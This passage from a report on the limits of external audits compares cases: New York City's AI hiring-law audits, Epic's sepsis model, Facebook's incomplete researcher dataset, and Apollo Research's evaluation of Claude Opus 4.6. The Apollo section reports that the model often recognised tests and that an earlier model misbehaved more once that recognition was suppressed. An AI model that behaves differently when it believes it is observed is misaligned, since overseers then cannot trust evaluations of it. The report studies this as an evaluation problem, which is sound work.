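Under a common rule of thumb in American employment law, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. In 53% of the audits, at least one group's ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together.

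Many other ratios might have been below 0.8 if the data had been complete. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues estimated how much this could matter. If a group has $a$ known applicants, of whom $s$ were successful, and $x$ applicants of unknown background all belonged to it, its true selection rate would be somewhere between

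$$\frac{s}{a+x} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{s+x}{a+x}.$$

Suppose the software selects 45 of a group's 100 known applicants, and the most successful group has a selection rate of 50%. The published impact ratio is then 0.9. If the background of 50 more applicants is unknown, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from 30% to 63%, and the ratio from 0.6 to 1.27.

By this method, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case because it assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to one group, which is unlikely. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the share fell to 28%, which still leaves many of the reassuring results uncertain. One auditor nevertheless declared that tools had "passed" its standards even when it was missing demographic data for the vast majority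 of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

The auditors also calculated ratios differently. The law compares each group with the most successful one, so no ratio should be above 1. But 54% of audits reported at least one that was, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups were eligible for the comparison.

### Employers that published nothing

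Few employers published an audit. Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found that 18 employers had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices telling applicants about the software. Gerchick and colleagues later found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies, although an industry survey reported that more than 98% of them used software to track applicants.

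These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. The law covers only software that employers rely on heavily, for example by giving its score more weight than any other factor. Employers judge for themselves whether they do, so two companies using the same software could reach opposite conclusions. An employer with no published audit may use no such software, may have decided that its software isn't covered, or may be breaking the law. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

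The published audits are probably not typical. An employer that finds a large gap between groups has a reason not to publish it, because doing so could invite a discrimination lawsuit. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year, and a lawsuit could cost much more. In the 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. This is compatible with the less favourable result from Gerchick and colleagues, because an audit usually reports many ratios and a single low ratio is enough to place it among the 53%. But both results may be better than those of employers that published nothing.

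New York City did little to check whether employers were complying with Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

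The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, in areas such as the auditors' independence, the data and the methods. Access can't explain the difference, since both had the same documents. The department had not used its own investigation workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

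Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller concluded that the department could but rarely did. The department blamed limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread violations. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to research why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which carried out a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues studied, so their firm stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

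WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained a new commissioner, more staff and a research division that can handle complex investigations, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) had concluded earlier, from interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Stricter enforcement could increase the number of audits, but it would not stop auditors from using the median or pooling other companies' data, because the rules allow both.

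To solve these problems, the auditors mainly needed complete applicant records and each employer's real cut-off. Access to weights would have solved almost none of them. To find out why a gap existed, the auditors would have needed more than the records and cut-offs.

### A sepsis model that did worse outside the developer's tests

In an older case, Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital record systems, sold a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had it by 2021, when Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test. They had the model's scores and the medical records for about 38,000 hospital stays, but not Epic's training data.

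Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents, but the Michigan researchers measured 0.63. At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model raised alerts for 18% of hospital stays, yet missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

The test did not establish why the figures differed. One likely reason emerged later that year, when the news site STAT reported that the model's inputs included orders for antibiotics. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis, so the model could score well by detecting the doctor's suspicion instead of the disease. This shortcut makes the model least useful before the doctor suspects sepsis, when a warning would help most. In 2024 another Michigan team, using records from 2018 to 2020, found that the original model did no better than chance when they counted only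 predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

In 2022 Epic released a new version that relied less on antibiotic orders and used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. It also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. From January 2025, a federal rule required suppliers of certified record systems to give hospitals information about how they had developed and tested such models. At the end of 2025 the government proposed dropping much of this requirement.

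Any hospital with good records could have discovered the poor performance without seeing the weights or the training data, but the hospitals had no independent test of the model before they started using it. Explaining the performance was harder, and a list of inputs and the developer's definition of sepsis would have helped a great deal.

### Researchers with half the data

Facebook's error in 2021 shows that an auditor can have extensive access and still be misled. The company had given outside researchers a large dataset on how its users viewed and shared links, through an academic partnership called Social Science One. The researchers used it to study subjects such as the spread of misinformation, mistakenly believing that it covered all American users.

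A dataset that Facebook gave researchers left out about half of the users it was supposed to cover. Facebook had omitted people whose political leanings its systems couldn't determine, which would probably make the remaining users look more politically engaged than the population as a whole. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, noticed the problem when the dataset's figures didn't match those in a report Facebook had published on its most widely viewed content. Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error, but some researchers had already published work based on the data.

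Analysis of the dataset alone could not have reliably shown that users were missing. Giglietto needed a second source, and it was partly luck that Facebook had published one. With access to Facebook's own systems, the researchers could have found the error earlier by counting the users themselves or reading the code that selected them. An AI auditor who receives a sample of a developer's training data is in much the same position. An honest mistake in selecting the sample can mislead the auditor as badly as deliberate distortion.

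### An evaluator that declined to judge

Sometimes an auditor recognises that its evidence isn't good enough. In early 2026, Anthropic gave Apollo Research early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 to test before the model's release that February. Apollo's tests look at how a model behaves when it could deceive people or work against its developers. Anthropic's system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reports that Apollo found no flagrant misalignment in its preliminary tests.

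Apollo did not treat this as a good result, because the model very often said that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its tests could provide little evidence for or against the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. It therefore could not tell whether the model would behave as well when it believed the situation was real.

More queries of the same kind would not have helped much, but more time might have, because Apollo could have designed tests that were harder to recognise. With records of the model's ordinary work, Apollo could also have compared that work with the model's behaviour in the tests. An evaluator with white-box access can try to suppress the model's recognition of a test. Anthropic had done this with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by steering its activations, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Steering can change other things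 about a model, so a steering experiment would not have settled the question on its own.

Apollo's refusal to draw a conclusion was more useful than a reassuring score would have been. New York's hiring audits had no equivalent, and an auditor could publish a ratio to two decimal places even if the scores were random or most applicants' backgrounds were missing.

### Which causes recur

| Case | Main cause | Would more access have helped? |
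|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Scope: the agreement left out training, safeguards and later events | Partly, especially experiments on the main model |
| New York hiring audits | Method and enforcement | Yes, to applicant records and cut-offs, but hardly to weights |
| Epic's sepsis model | Method: the developer's figures overstated how useful the model was in practice | Not needed to measure performance, but useful for explaining it |
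| Facebook's dataset | Access: researchers could see only what Facebook had selected | Yes, to the full data or the code that selected it |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Method: the model recognised the tests | Probably, to records of ordinary use and to activations, along with more time |

In three of the five cases, the audited organisation decided what the auditor would examine. OpenAI set the dates of METR's investigation, employers decided whether New York's law applied to them, and Facebook selected the users in its dataset. This can distort an audit even if the company only makes an honest mistake, as Facebook did.

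Unrealistic tests were just as common. New York's auditors used made-up scores and a cut-off that employers might not use, the test of Epic's model counted predictions made after doctors had begun to act, and Claude Opus 4.6 recognised Apollo's scenarios as tests. Deeper access to a model doesn't correct a test that measures the wrong thing. The clearest failure in New York was enforcement, because the department overlooked problems in public documents.
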